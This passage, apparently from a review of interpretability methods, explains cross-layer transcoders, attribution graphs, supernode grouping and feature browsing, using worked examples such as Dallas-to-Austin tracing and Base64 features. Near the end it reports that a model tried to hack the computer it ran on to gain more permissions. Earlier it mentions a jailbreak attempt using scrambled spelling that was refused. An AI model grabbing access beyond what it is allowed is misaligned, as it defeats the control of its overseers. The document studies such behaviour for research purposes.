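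Cross-layer transcoders make graphs shorter. Models often repeat a piece of information in layer after layer, and ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer, give every repetition its own feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in the first layer. In the researchers' comparison, the path from prompt to output averaged 2.3 in length with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with separate ones.

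However, cross-layer transcoders take a lot of computation to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 model would take about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end GPU. One with 5 million features for the 9-billion-weight version would take about 3,844 hours. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, has 30 million features.

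### From transcoder to graph

With a trained transcoder, the researchers build a graph for a prompt in six steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Replace the output of every MLP with the transcoder's prediction.
3. Add back the difference between each real output and its prediction. These differences become error nodes.
4. Freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and the numbers by which the model rescales its activations.
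5. Calculate how much each node contributes directly to every later node.
6. Remove the nodes and connections that matter least to the output.

The errors matter because the transcoder alone is a rough copy of the model. Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model with its largest transcoder in place of the MLPs, without steps 3 and 4, and its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. They made the test harder by choosing only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still gives the figure of about 50%.

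After steps 3 and 4, the substitute's output is identical to the original's. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that this holds only for that prompt, because the errors are specific to it. This match is also not evidence that the two work the same way, since adding the errors would make the outputs match even with a very bad transcoder.

The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likeliest next tokens. The weight of the edge from a source *s* to a target *t* is

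*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a* × *w*(*s*→*t*)

where *a* is the source's activation and *w* is the amount by which the target's input rises for each unit of it. For a cross-layer feature,

*w*(*s*→*t*) = Σ **d**(*l*) · *J*(*l*) **e**

The sum runs over the layers *l* from the source's layer to the one before the target's. At layer *l*, the source writes in the direction **d**(*l*). **e** contains the target's encoder weights, and *J*(*l*) describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention carry the signal from layer *l* to the target. With everything in between frozen, a feature's total input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a user who traces a path back to one cannot trace it further.

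### A graph with four nodes

Suppose a graph has a node for the token "Dallas", a Texas feature, an error node and the output "Austin". The weights are invented:

| From | To | Edge weight | Share of target's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | Texas feature | 3 | 75% |
| Error | Texas feature | 1 | 25% |
| Texas feature | "Austin" | 6 | 60% |
| "Dallas" | "Austin" | 3 | 30% |
| Error | "Austin" | −1 | 10% |

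The Texas feature has a total input of 4. If that is above the feature's threshold, its activation is also 4. With a *w* of 1.5, its edge to "Austin" then has a weight of 6. The last column ignores minus signs, so the shares for "Austin" are 6, 3 and 1 out of 10.

To find how much a node influences the output along all paths, the researchers put these shares in a table *P*, with a row for each target and a column for each source. They then calculate

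*B* = *P* + *P*² + *P*³ + … = (*I* − *P*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. *P* contains the direct connections, *P*² the paths with two steps, and so on. "Dallas" influences "Austin" directly (0.30) and through the Texas feature (0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45), for a total of 0.75. The Texas feature's influence is 0.60, and the error node's is 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.25. If the graph has several outputs, the program averages the influence on them, weighted by their probabilities.

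The replacement score is the share of influence that comes from the prompt's tokens rather than from errors. In the example it is 0.75. The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct input that comes from non-error sources, weighted by the node's influence on the output. "Austin" has a weight of 1 and gets 90% of its input from non-error sources, while the Texas feature has a weight of 0.60 and gets 75%. The completeness score is therefore (1 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.75) / 1.60, or about 0.84.

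The two scores can differ widely. For a prompt about contacting a patent examiner, cross-layer transcoders had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while separate transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. Longer paths probably explain much of the gap, because each step adds error. If errors supply 20% of the input at every step, tokens account for 64% of the influence after two steps and 41% after four.

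### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The explorer therefore keeps only the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80% of the total influence, and then the most important edges between them. This typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

Ameisen and colleagues show the effect of different thresholds on a prompt that asks for an acronym. Here the completeness score counts removed nodes as errors:

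| Threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The default threshold was chosen by hand as a compromise between keeping important paths and making the graph readable. Pruning can also make an answer look better explained than it is. In the four-node example, "Dallas" and the Texas feature account for 84% of the total influence, so a threshold of 0.85 would remove only the error node. The graph would then show only a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, although a quarter of the influence on the answer came from the error node, which nobody can interpret.

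### Tracing Dallas, Texas and Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model correctly added "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in training.

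A user who opens the graph sees the prompt along the bottom and the possible next tokens at the top. Clicking "Austin" lists the nodes with the strongest edges into it. These include features that promote the token "Austin", which the researchers label "say Austin". Clicking one of these features shows its inputs, which include "say a capital" features and Texas features. The Texas features trace back to "Dallas", and the "say a capital" features trace back to "capital".

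At each step, another pane shows the selected feature's top-activating examples and the tokens it promotes, so the user can check the label or write a new one. The user can also pin important nodes, which appear in a separate, smaller diagram, and combine features with similar roles into a group called a supernode.

The pinned diagram suggests that the model gets from Dallas to Texas, then combines Texas with "capital" to get Austin. The full graph also contains shortcuts that skip the middle step, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses both routes. This is a hypothesis about the substitute, so they had to change the features in Claude itself to find out whether Claude works the same way.

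### Testing the path

The researchers fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust either to fit the results. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas and "say Austin" features became less active, while the "say a capital" features hardly changed. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the "say a capital" features became less active and the Texas features hardly changed. These results fit a graph in which the state and the word "capital" follow separate paths that meet near the end.

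The model's answers changed too. Lin repeated the exercise in Neuronpedia's explorer with a small Gemma 2 model, as he describes in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (2025):

| Model | Change | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppress Dallas | Capitals of other states |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppress "say a capital" | Words other than capitals |
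| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Replace Texas with California | Sacramento |
| Gemma 2 | Suppress "capital" | Texas |
| Gemma 2 | Suppress Texas | Albany |
| Gemma 2 | Add California | Sacramento |

The Sacramento results are the most convincing because crude damage to a model could easily produce a wrong answer, but would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state whose features the researcher had inserted. Lindsey and colleagues had found Claude's California features on a separate prompt about Oakland. *ADAG* (2026) reports that later research found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B.

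The effects on other features are weaker evidence than they seem. During these tests, the researchers freeze the attention patterns and, up to a chosen layer, hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values. A direct effect of one feature on another then follows from the same arithmetic that produced the edge, so suppressing the Dallas features was almost certain to reduce the Texas features. The rest of the chain could still have failed, and Lindsey and colleagues regard the model's answer as the most important test.

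To change an answer, the researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their usual values instead of zero. They suspect that the features capture only part of the mechanism, so that setting them to zero leaves the rest working. They also typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect.

Another example shows how easy it is to read too much into a result. On the problem 36 + 59, Claude's graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if both last digits were 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, as if both were 6, but the model answered 91.

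Ameisen and colleagues also tested their graphs more systematically by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measuring how much each later feature changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence calculated from the graphs was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which. The researchers then made the same small changes in the 18-layer model and its substitute. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Claims about effects many layers away therefore need more testing than claims about nearby effects.

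### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say their published examples are successes. They know the tool best and warn that its interface takes time to learn, so newcomers trying their own prompts will probably succeed less often.

Many of the method's failures involve attention, because it takes attention patterns as given and doesn't explain them. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that attention went to that word because it came after "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the correct option. It doesn't show how the model identified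 1945 as the correct answer.

In other cases, errors hide how the model produced its response. When the researchers asked Claude for malware using scrambled spelling and random capitals, it refused. Almost all the nodes above the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This seriously limits the use of graphs for studying attacks on a model, since attackers often use unusual text.

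The graphs also leave out inactive features, some of which matter because they are inactive. Claude has features for being unable to answer, which other features suppress when a question mentions a well-known person. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing what kept these "can't answer" features at zero. The researchers found the "can't answer" features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", but the explorer does not show inactive features by default.

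Even a graph without errors might describe a different process from the model's, because a transcoder learns to predict the outputs of MLPs and can do so accurately using different computations. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features that repeatedly strengthened one another. The cross-layer graph is easier to read because it leaves this out, but it is wrong if the model works that way.

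Finally, the problem of wrong labels also affects graphs. For two-digit addition, the researchers could test a feature on all 10,000 possible problems to see exactly when it was active. This revealed many mistakes in the labels they had based on text examples alone. For instance, they had labeled one feature as representing any sum that ends in 5, when it actually represented adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Researchers can't test a subject like harmful requests this completely, so similar mistakes could go unnoticed.

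### The open-source release

At first, outsiders could explore Anthropic's published graphs but not easily make their own. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library on 29 May for making graphs of open models. Participants in the company's fellowship programme led the project, with help from Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia.

Hanna and colleagues wrote the library, also called circuit-tracer, which can build graphs for models with up to 14 billion weights, while earlier open-source programs handled only up to 2 billion. Transcoders are often much larger than the model they describe, so the library keeps most of their weights on disk and loads them only when needed. Users need only one prompt, whereas earlier methods required a dataset and a measure of success. According to its PyPI download page, *circuit-tracer*, the library includes the interface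 from the original papers.

Neuronpedia made it possible to create attribution graphs without installing anything. A visitor types a prompt and a few seconds later gets a graph from a small Gemma 2 model, with a label and examples for every feature. The web address stores the pinned nodes, so users can share their diagrams. Users had made almost 5,000 graphs by mid-June, according to Lin in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025), but nobody has reported how often users learned something true about the model from them.

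The graphs also needed different labels. Dozens of labels appear on one screen, so each has to be shorter than the sentence that fits on a unit page. Many important features are also easier to describe by the word they predict than by the text they respond to. In Lin's example, Neuronpedia's older method had labelled a feature "citation numbers". A new method also gives the labelling model the tokens that come next. Each of these was "8", so the new label was "say 8". Lin acknowledges that the new method may miss subtler patterns in longer passages.

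In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research published a joint review, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*. Four teams had split the work of training and comparing eleven types of transcoder. At the same time, Neuronpedia added steering to its explorer, so users could test a hypothesis on the page where they had formed it. It also added Qwen3 4B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Steering didn't yet work for this model, and prompts could have at most 64 tokens, far too few for most chatbot conversations.

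### Later tests and extensions

Open tools let other researchers test Anthropic's conclusions on different models. One of the best known is that Claude plans its rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed these features and activated one for "green", the last word changed only if they intervened at the line break. However, they found such evidence of planning in only about half of the poems they examined.

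*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) looked for the same effect in open models with open cross-layer transcoders. In one test with preregistered criteria, the researchers stopped a poem at the end of its third line, steered the model towards another rhyme and let it write the fourth line. One measure appeared to support planning, but it also counted lines that merely began with the inserted word and then happened to rhyme with it. After allowing for this, they found that steering added no genuine changes of rhyme and removed some that the model would have made without it.

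This shows that "rabbit" features at a line break in one of Neuronpedia's small models may not do the same job as Claude's. It doesn't refute the result for Claude, which is a different model with a much larger transcoder. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* links planning to model size, which might explain the difference.

Other researchers have applied the method to new kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a separate transcoder for each layer of a model that takes both images and text. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts transcoders to FLUX.1, an image generator that works in stages, by giving the transcoder the current stage as an input. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training cross-layer transcoders, the part of the process that takes the most compute.

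Some tools are designed to reduce the work of reading graphs. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) adds machine-written explanations to a graph for OLMo, an open model. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses the overall structure of graphs, rather than an interpretation of each feature, to look for signs that a step in a model's written reasoning is wrong.

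Attention remains the largest gap. Ameisen and colleagues explain that whether one token draws on another depends on pairs of features, one at each token. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has an average of 235 active features per token, so there are about 55,000 possible pairs for every two tokens. Neuronpedia now hosts an explorer from the research group OpenMOSS that includes attention. It replaces attention layers with sparser units, much as transcoders replace MLPs, and traces which features caused one token to draw on another. A graph of the "Aunt Sally" prompt could include the link between the two appearances of "Aunt", but users would have many more nodes and connections to read.

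## Grouping graph nodes into supernodes by hand and by rule

Even without attention, a pruned graph usually has too many nodes to read, and many of its features have similar functions. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) made graphs of a small Gemma 2 model for 15 short prompts. After pruning, each graph still had about 585 features. The developers of the circuit-tracer library had already annotated graphs for the same prompts by hand, sorting an average of 34 features per graph into six or seven supernodes and leaving out the rest. According to Patel and colleagues, fully annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours.

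### Reasons for merging nodes

The most obvious reason to merge two features is that their labels are similar, such as "Texas" and "Texas place names". A user can also merge features that get their input from the same nodes and affect the same outputs, or features that play the same role on the prompt being studied but differ on other prompts. For example, a polysemantic feature that responds to both Texas and country music can join a Texas group if only the Texas meaning matters for that prompt.

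Grouping features by their labels, by the text that activates them, or by their effects on the output can produce different supernodes. "Texas" and "say Texas" have similar labels, but the first feature is active when a text mentions Texas and the second just before it does. Two features may both respond to "Dallas" while one makes "Austin" more likely and the other makes it less likely. If their effects on "Austin" are +3 and −2 and the user merges them, the diagram shows only a weak effect of +1.

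### One graph, two stories

Suppose a model completes "The season after spring is" with "summer", and the pruned graph has only four features (the weights are invented):

| Feature | What it does | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| A | responds to names of seasons | to B (3) and C (2) |
| B | responds to summer, beaches and heat | to D (4) |
| C | promotes the names of all seasons | to the answer (2) |
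| D | promotes "summer" | to the answer (4) |

One user notices that all four features concern seasons and merges them into a "seasons" supernode. The diagram then runs from "spring" to seasons to "summer", as if the model detected the subject and output a likely season. Another user puts A and C in "seasons" and B and D in "summer". In this diagram, an arrow leads from seasons to summer, and the summer group provides two thirds of the support for the answer. This suggests that the model first determines the season and then outputs it. The graph contains the connection from A to B either way, but the diagram omits it when both features are in the same group.

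Both users described the features correctly. Something similar happened with one of the 15 prompts, a foreign-language sentence about the season after spring. The hand-made diagram has a general group for seasons, while Patel and colleagues' automatic method produced a "say summer" group.

The diagram with two groups is easier to test because it predicts that the model will name a different season if someone suppresses only the summer features. The diagram with one group makes no such prediction because it doesn't separate the summer features from the others.

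### What each choice can hide

Users first choose which nodes to drop. The 15 hand-made diagrams left out more than 90% of the features. Features for grammar and punctuation are natural candidates, though dropping them could remove the reason for the model's answer. For example, the model should continue one of the prompts, "The keys on the cabinet", with "are" because the subject is plural. Leaving out weaker nodes can also hide competing answers, or a shortcut such as the direct route from Dallas to Austin.

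A supernode's name can be too broad or too narrow. The name "places" may fit every feature in a group, but it doesn't show that some respond only to Texas. Calling the group "Texas" makes the diagram easier to follow, but may hide that half of the features also respond to Oklahoma.

Users also have to decide when to stop grouping nodes, and the graph has no built-in stopping point. Most will probably stop when the diagram makes sense to them, which happens sooner if they already expect a particular answer. Someone who expects the model to go from Dallas to Texas to Austin can find features for each step and never look at the hundreds that remain.

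### Probe prompting

Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, replaced some of these choices with fixed rules, which sort features by their responses to a few specially written prompts. Birardi and Paulo, in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, presented a revised version at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. It has five steps:

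1. Keep the features that account for 95% of the influence, usually 200 to 700 of them.
2. Give a language model the original prompt and a list of concepts that the graph should contain, and have it write four or five related prompts. For a question about the state containing Wilmington, one of these was "The capital city of Delaware is Dover".
3. Record how active each feature is on every token of the new prompts.
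4. Give each feature a role and a name according to the rules.
5. Merge features that have the same role and name.

The program classifies a feature that peaks on only one word as a detector for that word. A feature in layer 7 or later that peaks mainly on words like "is" becomes a "say X" feature, where X is the nearest content word within seven tokens. A feature represents a relationship if its activation is spread across the sentence, which the program defines as (peak − average) / peak being below 0.45. For example, activations of 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0 give 0.8, while 10, 8, 6, 8 and 8 give 0.2. Most other features become concept features, which may peak on several related words.

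Birardi chose the cut-offs by adjusting them on trial graphs. Moving any one of the four main cut-offs by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features, so the exact values matter little. The choice of four roles is harder to justify, since clustering programs found 8 to 13 natural groups in the same measurements. The rules also depend on a list of 87 English function words, and they failed on a French prompt until Birardi added French words to the list.

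In the 2025 version, the grouped features alone had a replacement score of 0.57 and a completeness score of 0.83 on each of two capital-city prompts, compared with about 0.71 and 0.90 for the full graphs. The 2026 version gives 0.53 and 0.83 for the Dallas graph, where the rules put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. A hand-made diagram of the same graph, with about 20 features in five supernodes, scores 0.30 and 0.70. The higher scores don't show that the rules form better groups, because both scores count omitted features as errors. They rise when a diagram keeps more features and hardly change when someone regroups those features.

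Birardi also compared the rules with geometric clustering, which groups features whose lists of activations point in similar directions. Features grouped by the rules peaked on the same token more consistently (0.425 against 0.183 on a scale from 0 to 1), although the geometric groups were more compact. But this measure favours the rules, because they use peak tokens to form the groups. The 2026 version compares the groups with random features instead, because the field has no standard clustering method.

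### Swapping one answer for another

Most of the evidence in the 2026 version comes from about 45,000 interventions (45,596 in the conference abstract, 44,596 in the preprint), each of which tries to replace one answer with another. For example, the model correctly names Indianapolis as the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne. When the researchers suppressed the groups for Indiana and its capital and amplified those from a graph about Minnesota, the model began its answer with "St", for Saint Paul.

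They did this for pairs of US states, books, products and paintings. Each graph had groups for the thing named in the prompt, the intermediate concept and the answer. The table shows how often the new answer appeared in the model's output:

| Subject | Pairs | All groups, standard strength | Best groups and strength | Random features, best strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 2,450 | 31.4% | 72.8% | 0.7% |
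| Books | 90 | 6.7% | 77.8% | 0% |
| Products | 132 | 23.5% | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Paintings | 90 | 4.4% | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The second column of percentages is generous, because the researchers tried seven combinations of groups at several strengths for each pair and counted the best result. They made fewer attempts with random features, using three sets per pair. The preprint also gives a higher figure of 4.6% for random features in the state swaps. Still, luck can't plausibly explain the large gaps for states and books, so the groups clearly contain features that promote particular answers. The abstract's claim that the supernodes behave as predicted in all four domains is too strong for paintings, where most swaps failed even with the best settings.

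### What testing a group can establish

Testing a whole supernode shows what its features do together, but it may provide little evidence that the group's name is right. If suppressing a "Texas" group makes "Austin" less likely, the result would also fit a group named "southern states" or "places near Dallas". Random features can also pass such a test. In the state swaps, suppressing them removed the original answer 83% of the time, compared with 93% for the named groups. For the other three subjects, suppressing random features removed the original answer more often than suppressing the named groups did.

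As with Sacramento in the earlier tests of the Dallas graph, a specific new answer is much better evidence that a group's name is right than the loss of the old answer. When Birardi tried to change the answer for Vermont to the capital of Kansas, the model answered Hutchinson, another city in Kansas, instead of Topeka. The "Kansas" group may therefore represent cities in Kansas. In another test, amplifying a "company" group for Oculus should have led to its founder, Palmer Luckey, but it promoted "Rift", the name of an Oculus product. The researchers could see a problem with the group's name in both tests only because they had predicted a particular word.

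Testing where a group should begin and end is even harder. Suppose three Texas features each add 2 to the logit for "Austin". If a user includes a fourth feature that adds nothing, suppressing the group still lowers the logit by 6. Birardi's comparison of hand-made and automatic groups for the Dallas graph shows that very different boundaries can pass the same test about equally often. The aim was to change the answers for 49 other states to "Austin". The hand-made groups succeeded for 38 states, amplifying an average of 4 features per attempt, while the automatic groups succeeded for 40, amplifying an average of 97.

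When the program shuffled the names of the hand-made groups, all 49 swaps failed. The program uses the names to choose which groups to amplify, so the names must contain some correct information. But a shuffle might exchange "Texas" with "capital", which is a much bigger error than naming a group "Texas" instead of "southern states".

### Grouping by connections or labels

*ADAG* introduced a method that groups units by their connections. For each pair of units, the program compares how much each token in the prompt contributes to them, which gives an input similarity *a*, and how much they contribute to each possible answer, which gives an output similarity *c*. It changes negative values to zero and combines the two:

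similarity = 2*ac* / (*a* + *c*)

Two units with identical inputs (*a* = 1) but partly opposite effects (*c* = −0.5) get a similarity of 0, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.25. This keeps units that support an answer apart from those that oppose it. On questions about state capitals, the method found a cluster in Llama 3.1 8B that suppresses southern capitals. Setting it to zero raised the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 98.4%. A user could easily miss this small effect if the cluster were part of a general "capitals" group.

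The researchers still had to choose the number of clusters, which was 64 for the capitals and 20 for a study of harmful medical advice. They also acknowledge that there were no established criteria for a good supernode, so they defined their own.

They then compared an expert's descriptions of eight hand-made groups with descriptions written by language models. The two were about equally good at describing which tokens affected a group (average scores of 0.78 and 0.77), and the language models were better at describing the group's effect on the answer (0.81 against 0.65). However, the researchers used the best of 20 machine-written descriptions for each group.

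Patel and colleagues group features using only their labels. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini describes every feature, groups the 50 most influential ones, assigns the rest in batches and then tidies the result. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features. On 100 questions about capitals, the method found a group for the intermediate state or country 97 times. It missed a suitable feature in two of the other cases, and in the third, the pruned graph had none.

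To compare these groups with the hand-made ones, the researchers gave a language model ten feature descriptions and asked it to pick the one that belonged to a given group. It was right 81% of the time for the groups GPT-5 mini made from the top 50 features and 67% of the time for the hand-made groups. But GPT-5 mini had used such descriptions to form its groups, which gave them an advantage. When the test used passages of text instead, both kinds of group scored 82%.

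A group can be coherent and score well on these tests without explaining anything about how the model adds. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude computes the last digit and the approximate size of a sum along separate paths. But when Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 additions in Gemma 2, only 12 of 1,885 groups had names that referred to a step in the calculation. Most had names like "plus sign" or "digit tokens". The groups still scored 87% on the test with descriptions, where guessing would give 10%.

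### Human judgement and automatic rules

The arithmetic result is the best argument for grouping by hand. People who trace a graph can work backwards from the answer, see which features feed into which, and revise a feature's label after seeing its neighbours. Patel and colleagues point out that their method ignores how features connect and where they occur in the prompt. Grouping features only by similar labels can't show that two paths combine to produce a sum.

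The same freedom lets people write the answer they expect into the diagram. Automation doesn't remove this problem, because the programs' instructions contain similar judgements. Patel and colleagues give GPT-5 mini the prompt and the model's likeliest answers, and tell it to choose the level of detail that best explains them. In the instructions, they call sentence structure "mostly pointless" unless the prompt is about it, but later forbid grammatical groups under any circumstances. Birardi's method starts from a list of expected concepts. Finding Texas in a graph about Dallas is less impressive when the program was told what to look for, although the swap tests show that such groups often affect the answer.

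Rules have the advantage that other people can read them, change them and rerun them on the same graph. Users who work by hand can get some of this benefit by recording why they dropped or merged each node, and by finalizing the groups before testing them, as Lindsey and colleagues did.

It would also help to know how much people agree. One measure is the share of feature pairs that two people treat alike, by either grouping them together or separating them. The two season diagrams above agree on only two of six pairs. Birardi writes that researchers produce inconsistent categories when they analyze graphs manually, but gives no figure. Patel and colleagues compare their groups with only one hand-made version of each graph, so they can't show whether the program differs from a person more than two people would differ from each other.

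## Open-ended browsing as a research practice

Researchers build an attribution graph to answer a question about one prompt, such as how a model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin". They also browse with no particular question, opening page after page to find out what a model contains. Supporters think a young science has to begin this way, while critics think it mostly produces attractive stories. Researchers have recently gathered some evidence on this dispute by searching models for behaviours that someone else had hidden in them.

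### The comparison with early microscopy

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) makes the best-known case for browsing. Olah and colleagues write that scientists made little use of the microscope for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The book changed biology even though it only described what Hooke saw and didn't measure anything or test a theory. *Zoom In* argues that the study of neural networks is at a similar stage, because researchers don't yet agree on what to study or how to judge results.

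Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, many of which puzzled them at first. For example, they did not expect to find neurons that detect boundaries between fine and coarse detail, but came to think the network uses them to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

Being familiar with a model's units can also help in everyday work. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Base64 (a format described below) so consistently that they used it to check quickly whether a new dictionary had trained properly.

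The essay also mentions a warning from the history of the microscope. Theodor Schwann's early cell theory, set out in 1839, claimed that cells form much as crystals do, which was badly wrong. Biologists could see cells and still believe a false account of where they came from.

### Patterns, favourites and untested stories

One objection is that people see patterns even when the patterns mean nothing. In the BERT study described earlier, both judges saw a pattern in 14% of the random sets of ten sentences. At that rate, a browser with 4,096 pages of random sentences would have about 570 pages that seemed meaningful, and a visitor who browsed until something looked interesting would soon find one.

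Long experience doesn't necessarily help. After thousands of hours studying image networks, Olah and colleagues concluded that the typical neuron is understandable, and that even the mysterious ones usually have a simple explanation. But someone who keeps studying a puzzling page until it makes sense could reach this conclusion even if it were false. In the blind ratings of 2023, the median neuron of a small language model scored 0. Neurons in image networks may well be clearer, but the 2023 study, which Chris Olah also worked on, relied much less on the researchers' impressions.

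Researchers also tend to publish the units they remember. These can give readers too favourable an impression of the rest, as can the features on a browser's front page.

The most serious objection is that nobody tests the stories. *Zoom In* agrees that claims about neurons should be falsifiable, and gives seven arguments that one family of neurons detects curves:

- Gradient ascent produces images of curves.
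- Photographs that strongly activate the neurons contain curves at the expected angle.
- The neurons respond to artificial curves at that angle, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
- When the researchers rotate a photograph, one neuron's activation fades and the neuron for the next angle becomes active.
- The largest weights from an earlier group of curve neurons are themselves arranged in a curve.
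- Later neurons for circles and spirals use the curve neurons as expected.
- When the researchers set the weights by hand to detect curves, the result behaved much like the original neurons.

The last argument is especially convincing because nobody could choose working weights with only a vague idea of what the neurons do. Even so, the researchers can't rule out that the neurons occasionally respond to something else. Curves are also unusually easy to test, since a program can draw one at any angle. The essay acknowledges that some of these tests take a lot of effort for more abstract units. Sarcasm, for example, can't be generated by a program at every strength.

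### The three Base64 features

Bricken and colleagues describe a discovery that began with browsing and passed a later test. Base64 is a way to write any computer file as text, using the letters A–Z and a–z, the digits 0–9, and the signs + and /. Every four characters encode three bytes of the file, and in a plain-text file each byte is usually one letter, space or punctuation mark. The discovery went as follows:

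1. In a dictionary of 512 features, a single feature seemed to be active on every token of Base64 text. In the dictionary of 4,096 features, three features shared this work. The researchers noticed that the main one, feature 2357, skipped some tokens, and wondered what the other two were for.
2. They compared the tokens on which the features were active. Feature 2357 seemed to prefer letters, and feature 2364 preferred digits.
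3. They compared the tokens that these two features promote. The lists were similar, except that the digit feature gave much lower values to digits. The researchers traced this to the way the model splits text. It treats two digits in a row, such as "89", as one token, so a token that is a single digit never comes just before another digit.
4. The remaining feature, 1544, followed no obvious rule. But it responded particularly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. This suggested that it responds to Base64 that encodes ordinary text, as opposed to an image, for example.
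5. They decoded the top-activating examples of all three features. Examples for feature 1544 contained stretches that decoded to readable characters, and none of the examples for the other two did.

Decoding a fragment of Base64 requires knowing where a group of four characters begins. The researchers didn't know this, so they chose whichever stretch gave the most readable characters, which leaves some room for coincidence. But a random byte is a readable character only about 37% of the time. Sixteen random Base64 characters encode 12 bytes, and all 12 would be readable only about once in 150,000 tries.

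The researchers also checked the main feature, 2357. They found a similar one in their second model (correlation 0.85), while the closest neuron in the first model had a correlation of only 0.18 and also responded to code and parts of web addresses. The feature's correlation with an automatic measure of Base64 was low, at 0.38. The researchers mostly blame the measure, which also counts hexadecimal strings, for which the dictionary has a separate feature. This explanation is reasonable, although people can usually find a reason to discount a disappointing result.

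Few people would have thought to look for a feature that responds specifically to Base64 strings encoding text. The idea came from an odd token on a page, and the decoding test is the main evidence for it.

### Suppressing "security risk" features

An idea that seems just as natural can be wrong. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes how Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to study cases in which Claude Mythos, one of its 2026 models, tried to hack the computer it was running on to gain more permissions. Features for security risks, unsafe patterns and persistence after failure were active. A reader might guess that the first two helped cause the hacking and that suppressing them would make the model safer.

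When Anthropic suppressed these features, the model became more aggressive. The blog's explanation is that they normally help the model recognise an action as risky and avoid it. So the labels could have correctly described what the features respond to, even though the guess about their effect was wrong. This explanation came after the result, so it also needs a test. If it is right, strengthening the same features should make the model more cautious.

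### Detecting known concepts and discovering new ones

According to the same blog, attempts to use features for practical work such as lie detection have generally done no better than simpler methods. One such method is a linear probe, which detects a concept using a single direction, much like the MIT Media Lab's directions for a chatbot's traits. Google DeepMind has made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

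Such results matter a great deal to someone who wants to monitor a model for a known danger. They are weaker evidence against browsing, because building a probe requires examples of the concept, and nobody can collect examples of one they haven't thought of. Nobody had a reason to build a probe for Base64 that encodes text before feature 1544 was noticed. Once browsing has suggested a concept, a probe may well be the better way to detect it.

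This argument shows only that browsing could be useful. Showing that it is useful would require a study in which people look for something without knowing what it is, and find it more often with a feature browser than without one.

### The 2025 auditing game

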